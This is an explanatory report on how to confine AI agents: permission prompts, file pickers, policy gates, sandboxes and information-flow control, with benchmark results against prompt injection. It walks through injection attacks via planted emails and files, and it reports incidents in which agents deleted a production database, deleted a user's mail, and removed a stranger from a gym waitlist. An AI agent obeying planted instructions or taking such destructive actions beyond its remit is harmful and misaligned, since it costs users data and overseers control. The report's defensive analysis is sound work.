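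| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they had put off the decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for private data. That choice would not have blocked any required actions, since none used private data, but people had no way of knowing this when they wrote their rules.

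The model reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. So a reviewer that flags every unrequested action may still not protect Ana if it refers the actions to her and she approves them.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk. After correction for multiple comparisons, the group using its own rules showed a statistically reliable difference from the group deciding every time, but not from the group using model review. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a feeling of control is a poor guide to how well a permission system works.

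How an agent presents a request can also affect the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked about 200 people which data an imaginary assistant could share with various tools. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time, even though the researchers had warned them that the assistant might ask for too much.

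### Choosing a file as a way of granting access

Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, which infers permission from actions users already take. For example, an app that needs the camera contains a button drawn by the operating system. Pressing the button takes a picture and grants permission to take it, so the system doesn't need a separate prompt.

The system must check that the user really pressed the button. In their design, the kernel accepts only input from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, so an app can't press the button itself. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, which stops an app from placing it under a finger that is already moving to tap. An app can draw a fake button, but pressing it grants no access.

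A powerbox applies the same idea to files. It is a system dialog that gives an app access to only the file the user picks, as in a capability system. macOS uses one for sandboxed apps. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, the system runs the dialog in a separate process and then extends the app's sandbox to include the chosen file.

Suppose Ana wants her agent to email her lease to her landlord, and her Documents folder contains 400 files. With folder-wide consent, the agent asks for access to Documents and Ana agrees. The agent finds and attaches the lease, but it can also read the other 399 files, and if her consent is permanent, it can still read them next month. If the landlord's email contains a planted instruction to attach her tax return, the system will let the agent open that file too.

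With a powerbox, the agent asks for a document and the system opens the dialog. Ana picks the lease, and the agent gets access only to that file. If the agent follows planted text and tries to open the tax return, the attempt fails. Ana makes one choice in each case, but the powerbox exposes one file instead of 400.

The powerbox doesn't control where the lease goes, so a misled agent could still send it to the wrong person. The agent could also ask Ana to pick her tax return "for verification", and she might do it. Like a payment confirmation, the powerbox's dialog must be out of reach of an agent that operates her screen.

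Access can also be broader or last longer than Ana expects. If she picks a folder, macOS gives the app access to everything inside it, including nested folders. An app can save a bookmark that lets it reopen a chosen file after a restart. According to *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access*, an app can also keep access to a protected folder the user picked while the Mac's settings list that access as blocked.

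The larger difficulty is that a powerbox needs a person to choose. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* suggests that apps may not need separate dialogs for resources they use mostly in response to users' actions, but that background use should have its own authorisation. Agents do much of their work in the background. If Ana can't remember where she saved the lease, having to find it herself defeats the purpose of asking the agent. If she wants the agent to file her receipts every night, she has to give it standing permission to use a receipts folder.

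### Developers and administrators

A developer can set limits without interrupting the user at each step. *AgentBound* (2025) applies this to tool servers, programs that supply agents with tools. A server's developer declares the kinds of resource the server needs, and the user fills in the details, such as which folder or web address. If the agent tries to add a kind of permission that the developer did not declare, the system stops the program.

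Such lists suit tools with a fixed job, such as one that only fetches web pages and so needs the network but not files. They suit a general agent less well, because its list has to cover almost everything Ana might ask for. Developers also have an incentive to request too much, since only a missing permission causes them visible trouble. Many early Android apps requested more permissions than they needed. Roesner and colleagues still thought developers' lists were useful as an upper limit that the system enforces, as long as users did not have to judge them.

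An administrator can protect people who never open the settings. In Claude Code, administrators can fix the permission mode for a whole organisation and add "hard deny" rules for actions that the automatic classifier should never approve, even at a user's request. Despite their name, these rules are not a firm limit, because a model applies them and a user who leaves automatic mode can still run the action. An administrator who wants a firm limit also needs a sandbox or restricted accounts.

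A mandatory policy also suits some people poorly. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent share passport details only with recognised airlines. The rule obstructs someone who books through a specialist travel company, and it gives too little protection to someone who never wants an agent to share their passport details. Any mistake by the administrator also affects everyone at once.

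Some administrators let a model decide what an agent may reach. According to Anthropic, the health company Garner Health made automatic mode the default for all 550 employees, so that the company no longer depended on hand-written lists of permitted commands. Ana has no administrator at home, but phone makers play a similar role when they decide which assistants may control other apps.

### Letting a model infer the permissions

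A model could write narrow permissions for each task so that Ana doesn't have to. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can type a request for access to July's calendar, and a model turns it into a formal permission for that month. The system can also infer permissions from a task description. The user can review and change the result before it takes effect.

The obvious objection is that models guess wrong. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicts whether a user would share a piece of data, based on that user's past choices and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% of the time when it had no history for the user. If a task involved ten such decisions and the errors were independent, the model would get all of them right in only

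0.851^10 ≈ 0.20,

or about 20% of tasks. Some errors would only block something useful, but others would release data that Ana wanted to keep. "Right" also means only that the prediction matched the person's own choice. Nearly all the participants sometimes shared data that the task did not need, and a model trained on such choices could learn to do the same.

Letting the model predict permissions is easier to defend if Ana can check the predictions, especially if she sees them all before the task begins. She would then be reviewing something like a plan, and Claude Code users examine plans more critically than single requests. But the security of this approach depends mostly on what the model has read when it infers the permissions.

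Suppose Ana types, "Reply to my landlord and attach the lease." A model that sees only this sentence and her address book proposes three permissions: to read the landlord's latest email, to read the lease, and to send one message to the landlord's saved address. Ana accepts, and ordinary code enforces them. The agent then opens the email and finds a request to send her last three payslips to a different address. The agent may try to comply, but the code blocks it because the permissions were set before the agent read the email, and nothing in the email can change them.

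Now suppose the running agent can request more access from the model, and the model bases its decision partly on the email. The landlord apparently wants payslips and Ana wants to answer the landlord, so the model grants access to the payslips and the new address. Code will enforce this wider policy as strictly as the original, even though whoever wrote the email has in effect written part of the policy.

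The drawback of the first arrangement is that the landlord may really need the payslips. A system that can never extend its rules would fail at many ordinary tasks. The system could instead ask Ana, in a window that the agent doesn't control, whether to send these three files to this address, and tell her that the request came from an email. She might still approve a fraud, but she would be answering one specific question about an unusual step rather than one of many routine prompts.

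When Ana adds a request halfway through, the model that infers permissions should again read her words without the emails and web pages that the agent has collected. That model therefore has to be separate from the agent. Wu and colleagues would put their permission assistant in the surrounding software, where the agent's model can't reach it directly. *AC4A* can also infer permissions from an agent's plan, which is much safer if the agent made the plan before reading anything from outside.

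Giving up access is less dangerous than gaining it, so an agent could reasonably drop permissions without asking. But the system must still keep track of permissions that overlap. In *AC4A*, two permissions may cover the same month of a calendar, and removing one leaves the agent with access through the other. Christodorescu and colleagues want formal policy languages partly so that a system can calculate how each change affects an agent's total rights.

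An agent may also be able to widen its access by editing the files that store its permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. The system lets an agent edit the user's project freely but always asks the user before the agent writes elsewhere in the home folder, where the system's settings are. Cursor's sandbox on macOS goes further by having the kernel block changes to most of Cursor's settings folder. It also protects Git hooks, small scripts that Git runs automatically, because a confined agent could otherwise write a hook that would run outside the sandbox when the user used Git.

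## How much harm does enforcement outside the model prevent, and at what cost?

A test of enforcement should measure both how many attacks still succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still finish, because a system that refused every action would stop every attack but be useless. Researchers have published both measurements for several designs, but their tests use different tasks, models and attacks.

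### Separating the proposer from the executor

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a layer of ordinary code between an agent and Windows. It follows an old accounting rule that whoever proposes a sensitive operation must not also approve it. The layer has four roles:

- The planner drafts actions.
- The policy gate checks each action against a file of 17 rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny".
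- The executor rechecks the approval and then carries out the action.
- The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log. It can submit an action as a shell command or as a structured request. Shell commands are hard for the gate to judge because a shortened name, a link and a variable can all refer to the same protected file, and a Python script can delete the file without using a delete command. A structured request has fixed fields for the operation, the full path and the other inputs, so the gate does not have to interpret shell syntax.

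Each approval can be used only once, and only for the exact bytes the user approved. Suppose Ana approves a script that clears a temporary folder, and the gate records a fingerprint of the script. If the agent then rewrites the script to delete her photos, the executor computes a different fingerprint and refuses to run it.

Jing wrote both the system and the 313 test cases. The cases consist of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. The attack figures below cover 117 of the disguised attacks, because Windows could not have run the other five. Jing counts "ask" as permission, assuming that a hijacked agent might approve its own request.

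| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 100% |
| Full layer with four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| Full layer and operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The last two rows differ only in the sandbox, so the sandbox accounts for the drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It caught links, shortened names and Python file operations that the gate had missed. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes the general problem that a tool call can pass every check on its text and still read stored passwords and send them out when it runs. The fingerprint check made no difference to the disguised attacks, but it raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

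The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The two rates match partly by luck, because none of these five attacks was among the five predicted to succeed in the model. One of the attacks that took effect was a genuine escape. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the work folder only on the drive that held the folder, so a command silently deleted a file on another drive.

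A paired test gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran the same 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off. Turning it off let 45 more attacks succeed, and every attack that succeeded with it on also succeeded with it off.

The headline figure also excludes openly dangerous operations, 23.0% of which the full system still permitted under the same counting rule. A person would have been asked about some of those permitted operations, so the true figure depends on how carefully that person answers.

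### What the extra layer costs

The sandbox blocked six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%. Most of these blocks happened because the gate allowed writing in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed it only in the session's working folder. Making the two lists of allowed folders match could prevent some of them.

The gate makes its decisions without a model, so it uses no tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). A check took 4–6 milliseconds with an empty log, but some lookups took 676 milliseconds once the log had 50,000 entries. A few hundred decisions a day would produce that many entries within a month or two. After Jing changed how the system reads the log, finding a recent entry took less than a millisecond, but finding the oldest still took 228 milliseconds.

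Jing also tried relying on the model alone, instructing three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and having them judge 150 of the cases five times each. Claude Opus 5 permitted 89.8% of the disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Together, they held up only one ordinary task. But "ask" counted as permission here too, so a model that correctly asked Ana every time would have scored as a complete failure. The result therefore does not show that the models failed to notice the danger.

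### Four defects that design review missed

Testing exposed four mistakes in Jing's own implementation:

- The gate originally took a fingerprint of the request but not of the file. An agent could get approval, swap the file and run the new one. Two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file.
- An approval could work more than once, and the system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse one.
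- When several processes wrote to the log at the same time, some records disappeared: 9.66% with two writers and 31.32% with eight.
- A programming error made two kinds of structured request fail every time. The system treated each failure as a refusal, so it looked stricter when part of it was simply broken.

Design review found none of these defects. The first two appeared only because the tests actually tried to delete a file and reuse an approval. The last could mislead anyone who judges a defence by its attack figures, because a broken feature improves those figures. One researcher found these defects on one Windows computer, with tests written for the purpose, so other people's tests may well find more.

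### Keeping track of where information came from

Jing's gate allows or blocks an action without taking into account what the agent has read. If Ana's agent may forward documents, the gate will let it forward one at a stranger's request. Information-flow control can distinguish Ana's requests from a stranger's by tracking labelled data. Later designs built on three from 2025, two of which track data and one of which limits tool calls.

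*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as a system with two models. A privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, so an email cannot add a step to it. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against the rules before making it.

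*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. It stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If Ana asks the agent to add any meeting requests to her calendar, a quarantined model reads the emails and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether they contain one. A second query extracts the date and guests into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The planning model never sees the emails, and an attacker can do little with one yes-or-no answer.

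*Progent* (2025) checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and inputs. A model can write the list for each request and update it as results arrive.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework. Each tool carries labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. SEAgent builds a graph of how information has passed between tools and agents, then checks it for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from a tool that reads unfiltered outside text to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Another blocks sending email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action, whereas a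 fail-safe default would block it.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, track people instead of tools. Their system keeps a list of everyone whose information has influenced an action. It permits the action only if every person on the list has the right to perform it. For a set of people X, the permitted actions are

Permitted(X) = {actions a : every person in X has the right to do a}.

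Adding a person to X can only remove actions from this set, so reading a new document may reduce what the agent can do but cannot expand it. The rights come from the organisation's existing access-control system, so nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent.

### An email that asks for a contract

Suppose Ana asks her agent at work to deal with her unread mail, and one message asks it to forward a client's contract to an outside address. Under Conflux's rule, the request would go as follows:

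1. Ana's request starts the task, so the list contains only Ana.
2. The agent opens the email, and the system adds its sender to the list.
3. The model follows the email and proposes forwarding the contract.
4. The system checks who supplied the important inputs. The address came from the sender, who is already on the list.
5. Ana has the right to forward the contract, but the sender does not, so the system refuses.

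The system doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. The rule would also block the request if the sender were Ana's lawyer and needed the contract, unless the company had given the lawyer that right.

Changing the order of tasks can help. If Ana first tells the agent to send the contract to the lawyer's address in her contacts, it can do so before it opens any mail. Reordering won't help if the only copy of the address is in the lawyer's email, because the agent has to open that email before it can send the contract.

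SEAgent would block the forwarding because the information came from a tool that reads outside text, no matter who wrote that text. CaMeL's plan would include a forwarding step only if Ana had asked for one. Conflux can allow colleagues more if they hold the right themselves. But nobody else would normally hold any rights on Ana's own phone, so reading a single email could stop the agent from making any change for the rest of the task.

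### What Conflux's theorem covers

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action takes effect if someone who influenced it lacks the right to perform it. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Every relevant action goes through the check.
- The records name everyone who influenced the action, including anyone who affected the choice of tool or recipient.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
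- The action that runs is the one the system checked, under the permissions in force at that moment.
- The list of people is complete enough to use: it is not empty and contains no unknown author.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. If an attacker controls a mail gateway and blocks a message that would have changed the agent's decision, the records list the senders of the messages that arrived but not the attacker.

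The theorem also does not cover messages, which Conflux treats as disclosures under separate rules. It would cover the contract email only if the system also gave each person an explicit right to send messages. It does not guarantee that recipients or amounts are sensible, that nothing leaks through side channels, or that the agent can finish any task. An attacker who already holds the necessary right can still misuse it.

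So far there are no measurements of Conflux stopping attacks on a working agent. Its runs on AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests, only read data, so they contained no harmful changes to block. A simulation without a language model does show why good records matter. It included 208 tasks that the system could safely complete and 48 that an attacker could exploit:

| Whose rights the system checks | Safe tasks refused | Exploitable tasks that went wrong |
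|---|---|---|
| Only the person who made the request | 0 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
| Everyone who might have written the data | 35 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone confirmed to have contributed | 0 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

Enforcement stopped the agent from completing about one task in six when records of authorship were vague, and none when they were exact. But real mailboxes and shared documents rarely record authorship that exactly.

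### Results on a shared benchmark

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. Two of its creators, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, later worked on CaMeL. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' figures for CaMeL and Progent, along with its own tests of Progent. The table gives results without and then with each defence.

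| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' test | None within its threat model | 84% → 77% | About 2.8 times the tokens |
| FIDES, developers' test | 152 → 0 | Office 75% → 59%; travel 70% → 41%; banking 98.8% → 52.5%; Slack 93.3% → 47.6% | No overall figure |
| SEAgent, developers' test | 39.14% → 0% | Measured on other tasks | Measured on other tasks |
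| Progent, developers' test | 39.9% → 1.0% | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison |
| Progent, test by Narisetty and colleagues | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% | About 15 times the model calls |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless because the teams used different models, and Narisetty and colleagues ran only eight user tasks in each of three settings, with a small model.

Some of the zeros are also partly due to how the teams set up the tests. To decide which data FIDES should treat as untrusted, Costa and colleagues marked every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. In everyday use, nobody knows in advance which fields attackers will target. They also compare FIDES mainly with a simple agent under the same strict rules, which it beats by 8 percentage points on average. FIDES completes fewer tasks than an agent without any rules in every setting.

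Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on ordinary work using API-Bank, a separate set of tool-use tasks, and it did about as well as an unprotected agent. It scored higher on tasks with one tool or at least three, and lower on tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). It wrongly blocked only two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Running times were similar without SEAgent's memory component, which raised them from about two seconds to between three and six. These results do not show how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent would have blocked, and many of those tasks involve acting on outside text, which its rules forbid.

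On Narisetty and colleagues' office tasks, no attack succeeded even without Progent, because the small model ignored the planted text. Adding Progent therefore prevented no attacks, but it cut the share of tasks completed from 56.3% to 28.5%.

### When the plan has to change

Most AgentDojo tasks suit a defence that fixes its plan in advance. Before it starts, an agent that has to pay the bill in a named file can list both steps, reading the file and then sending the money. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 97 tasks require a new plan along the way, and introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require one. In one typical situation, the agent can finish the job only by following an instruction from an outsider, a shop's checkout page that tells it to log in first.

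The results with GPT-4o, over 560 combinations of task and attack, were:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can revise its limits | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models. With the other three, Progent completed between 3% and 25% of the tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues made the test harder for both systems by telling the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. CaMeL would normally ask when an action depends on outside text.

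Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, completed 55% of the tasks, and 9.0% of the attacks on it succeeded. The 9.0% covers only one standard form of attack. On these results, the model may suit someone who mainly wants the work done better than any of the defences outside the model.

Later attempts to extend the 2025 designs have had mixed results. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate a computer's screen, a version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked only shell commands and found no measurable gain in security, though the full designs might have done better.

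Fixed plans can also fail when an attacker changes the data they use, even if the steps stay the same. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to give the user's daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to that message, so CaMeL followed the correct steps but gave the attacker access.

### Why a proof does not make the policy right

Proving that CaMeL follows its plan would not reveal its mistake with the door. A proof about an enforcer shows that it applies its rules, but someone still has to choose those rules. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) make this distinction unusually clear in *Agenra* because they checked much of their enforcer with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

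In the main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. An early version of the policy required the text to be public and the address to be Alice's. The enforcer applied both rules correctly, but it would also have let the agent send Alice any other public text, including text an attacker supplied. The policy also needed to require that the text come from the tool that removes the report's private parts. Even with that rule, an attacker's text could pass if the agent ran it through the same tool first, so the policy needed another rule about the tool's input.

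A small change to a correct policy can also break it. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the system searches its permissions in order:

1. Delete B once.
2. Delete A once.

Ana's administrator makes a seemingly harmless change, widening the first permission to "delete A or B once". When the agent deletes A, the system uses up this permission because it comes first and now matches. The remaining permission covers A but not B. Although the enforcer has made no mistake, the agent can no longer finish the job, and it can delete A again if someone restores it.

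Shivakumar and colleagues built checks that warn when a policy change would break a permitted workflow. On 51 changes that they wrote themselves, the checks approved all 21 that broke no workflow and none of the 30 that did. The checks do not establish that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two keeps every old workflow intact but also lets the agent send the report twice.

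### Attackers who respond to the defence

Nearly all the attack figures above measure how a defence handled a fixed list of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and try again.

Defences that train the model or filter its input have failed against attacks tailored to them. Narisetty and colleagues cite work in which such attacks broke most of twelve defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the twelve had reported attack success rates close to zero. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. In one set of coding tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

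Fixed rules should hold up better against repeated attacks, because they give the same answer to the same request every time. The attacker has to find a different request that the rules allow, or a part of the system that still relies on a model. In Progent, for example, a model updates the rules after reading tool results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in those results could lead the model to relax the rules.

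Narisetty and colleagues targeted this weakness with planted text that presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already approved. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the ordinary attack. They suspect the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and they tried only one hand-written attack on one small model. They have not yet tested an attack that asks only for actions the rules already permit, which the gate would not block.

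## What harm can a confined agent still do?

Ana's agent can still do harm even if her sandbox has no flaws, her policy contains exactly the rules she meant to write, and the agent stays within them. An attack that uses only permitted actions will pass every check, and some harm doesn't require an attacker.

### A leak that breaks no rule

Matthew Green, the cryptography professor who writes Cryptography Engineering, gives the example of an agent planning a dinner for six. The agent needs permission to read the user's messages and to query a search service. From Ana's messages, it learns which evenings the guests are free, and also about Mike's peppercorn allergy and his affair. To find a restaurant quickly, it can ask a more powerful model that can search the web. Green imagines a query containing thirty detailed facts about the guests and the purpose of the meeting.

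Ana permitted both steps, so neither the file rules nor the network rules block the query. A restaurant search needs perhaps four facts: the evening, the number of guests, the part of town and the ingredient to avoid. The query also gives the search company 26 other facts that it doesn't need. This data travels openly in a message that the task requires, whereas Lampson's confinement problem included programs that hide data in legitimate messages.

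The protections on Apple's servers don't cover a query that the agent sends elsewhere. Green points out that the company receiving the query can learn what Ana wants, partly from conversations she had years ago, and that if the same company designed the agent, it has a commercial reason to encourage long queries. It is unclear how far this applies to Siri. A reader replied that Siri's agents can't access the public internet and rely on a web index that Apple maintains, but the reader had not kept the sources.

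A form with four fixed fields would keep the affair out of the query, but it would work for this dinner only if its designer had allowed for unusual allergies.

### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

The same agent can leak far more if an attacker is involved. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can tell it to fetch the private data and send it out.

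A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a tool for GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. The tool could read public bug reports written by anyone, read private code, and publish changes that exposed that code. Companies have blocked almost all the reported attacks of this kind on their own products, usually by cutting off the route for sending data out. They can't do that for tools that Ana combined herself, so Willison advises users to avoid combining all three.

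Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise it. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes, such as a deletion triggered by a planted email.

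Suppose a spam email tells Ana's mail agent to collect her private messages and forward them to an attacker. Any of three restrictions would stop this, at different costs:

| Restriction | Permission removed | Why the attack fails | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | Reading strangers' text | The spam never reaches the model | Sorting unknown mail, answering new clients, open web research |
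| The agent has no access to private data | Reading the inbox | It has no private mail to forward | Any work on Ana's own mail |
| The agent sends mail only to trusted recipients or with Ana's approval | Sending freely | The forwarded mail does not go out | Writing to new people or making bookings while she is away |

An agent can do harm by trusting the person who gives it instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A filter for text from strangers would not have caught the instruction, because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing connections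 work in such a case.

Meta's rule also doesn't prevent the dinner leak, because the rule lets an agent have both private data and a way to send it out, which are all the leak requires. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

But Meta lets an agent switch from one pair of properties to another during a session, which would help with the dinner. The agent could first search the web without access to Ana's messages. It might download the menus of 40 restaurants and their free tables for the next seven evenings. The system would then permanently cut off the session's outside connections and give the agent access to the messages. The agent could use them to rule out unsuitable evenings and menus and show Ana a shortlist without live links, and she would book the table herself. The search company would learn only that somebody wanted a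 table for six that week. Text planted on a restaurant's page could still distort the shortlist, but it could not make the agent leak the messages.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a version of the third restriction, called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI said at launch that most users did not need it.

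With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of contacting live sites, so it can't send private data to a site by putting the data in a web address. Loading an image from the web carries the same risk, so ChatGPT might not show web images. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off agent mode and deep research and stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis.

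Ana could still upload her notes about the guests and ask for suggestions. But the stored restaurant pages might be out of date, and ChatGPT could not check for a free table or book one.

These limits don't depend on how the model behaves, but they don't prevent every harm. Planted text in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Lockdown Mode does not change network access in Codex. In company workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and data may leak through any of them. Ana can also turn the mode off for a single chat, perhaps when she wants to book the table. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode prevents every leak.

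### Damage inside the permitted folder

Confining an agent doesn't protect the files it is allowed to change. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen, and Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage their contents. Users can therefore make a folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. If Ana makes her receipts folder writable without deletion, the agent can't delete a receipt, but it may be able to overwrite one with a blank page. To recover the receipt, she needs an older version stored where the agent can't change it.

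Watching an agent is a weak safeguard because it works so quickly. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, about 466 files per second, even a user who stopped it after two seconds would have lost more than 900.

The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email was also acting within its permissions. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it only to suggest what to archive or delete, and the workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working text, and it lost her instruction to wait in the process. Making suggestions requires only permission to read, and an agent with only that permission could not have deleted her email even after losing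 the instruction.

Built-in undo for agents is patchy. Some coding agents can return code and a conversation to an earlier checkpoint, but Li and colleagues list transactions among the operating-system protections that agents lack. A transaction groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Without one, an agent that stops halfway through reorganising Ana's receipts may leave only half of them renamed.

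### Accounts that the device cannot narrow

A partition on Ana's laptop covers only what the laptop holds. Her mail and online backups are on other companies' computers. The laptop can block a connection to one of these services or let it through, but the service controls what each request may do, usually by checking the access token that comes with it.

Even permission to contact a single address can be too broad. Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers to work. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude instructions and an attacker's key for those servers. Claude then read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because its destination was approved. Anthropic now also checks for the session's own token, and it describes each permitted address as a grant of every function available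 there.

An agent with a broadly scoped access token can do more damage than it could with any program on the laptop. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

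A company called Railway hosted the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explains that the agent had been working on something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project, but the easiest way to create a token gave it far more access than the work required. PocketOS's founder said the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab writes that they only appeared unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data.

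A sandbox that hid the token could have prevented this deletion. It would not have helped if the agent had needed the token to publish an update, because Railway would have accepted any request that carried it, including the deletion. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

A remote service can also have flaws that none of Ana's settings would fix. In August 2026, an Australian man's assistant exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), adds that the agent could not reverse this. The Coalition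 for Secure AI, CoSAI (2026), argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent, because it used its legitimate access. The gym's system, which only the gym could fix, checked whether the agent could use the cancellation function but not whose booking it was cancelling.

### Narrower tokens, spending limits and undo

Services can issue tokens with fewer powers. With a token limited to a test project, the PocketOS agent could have deleted only test data. Claude Cowork keeps the user's main credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the machine a token with fewer powers for each session. That token can be cancelled without logging the user out.

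If a service offers only broad tokens, a separate program on Ana's side can hold the token and give the agent a few fixed operations. McKerchar calls this a sealed tool in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos. For example, the agent might ask for a list of bookings, and the program would write the request and return only the list. The agent never gets the token, cannot change where the request goes, and cannot do anything the tool's author left out. It can still misuse the operations it has. McKerchar found no single project that offered the whole arrangement.

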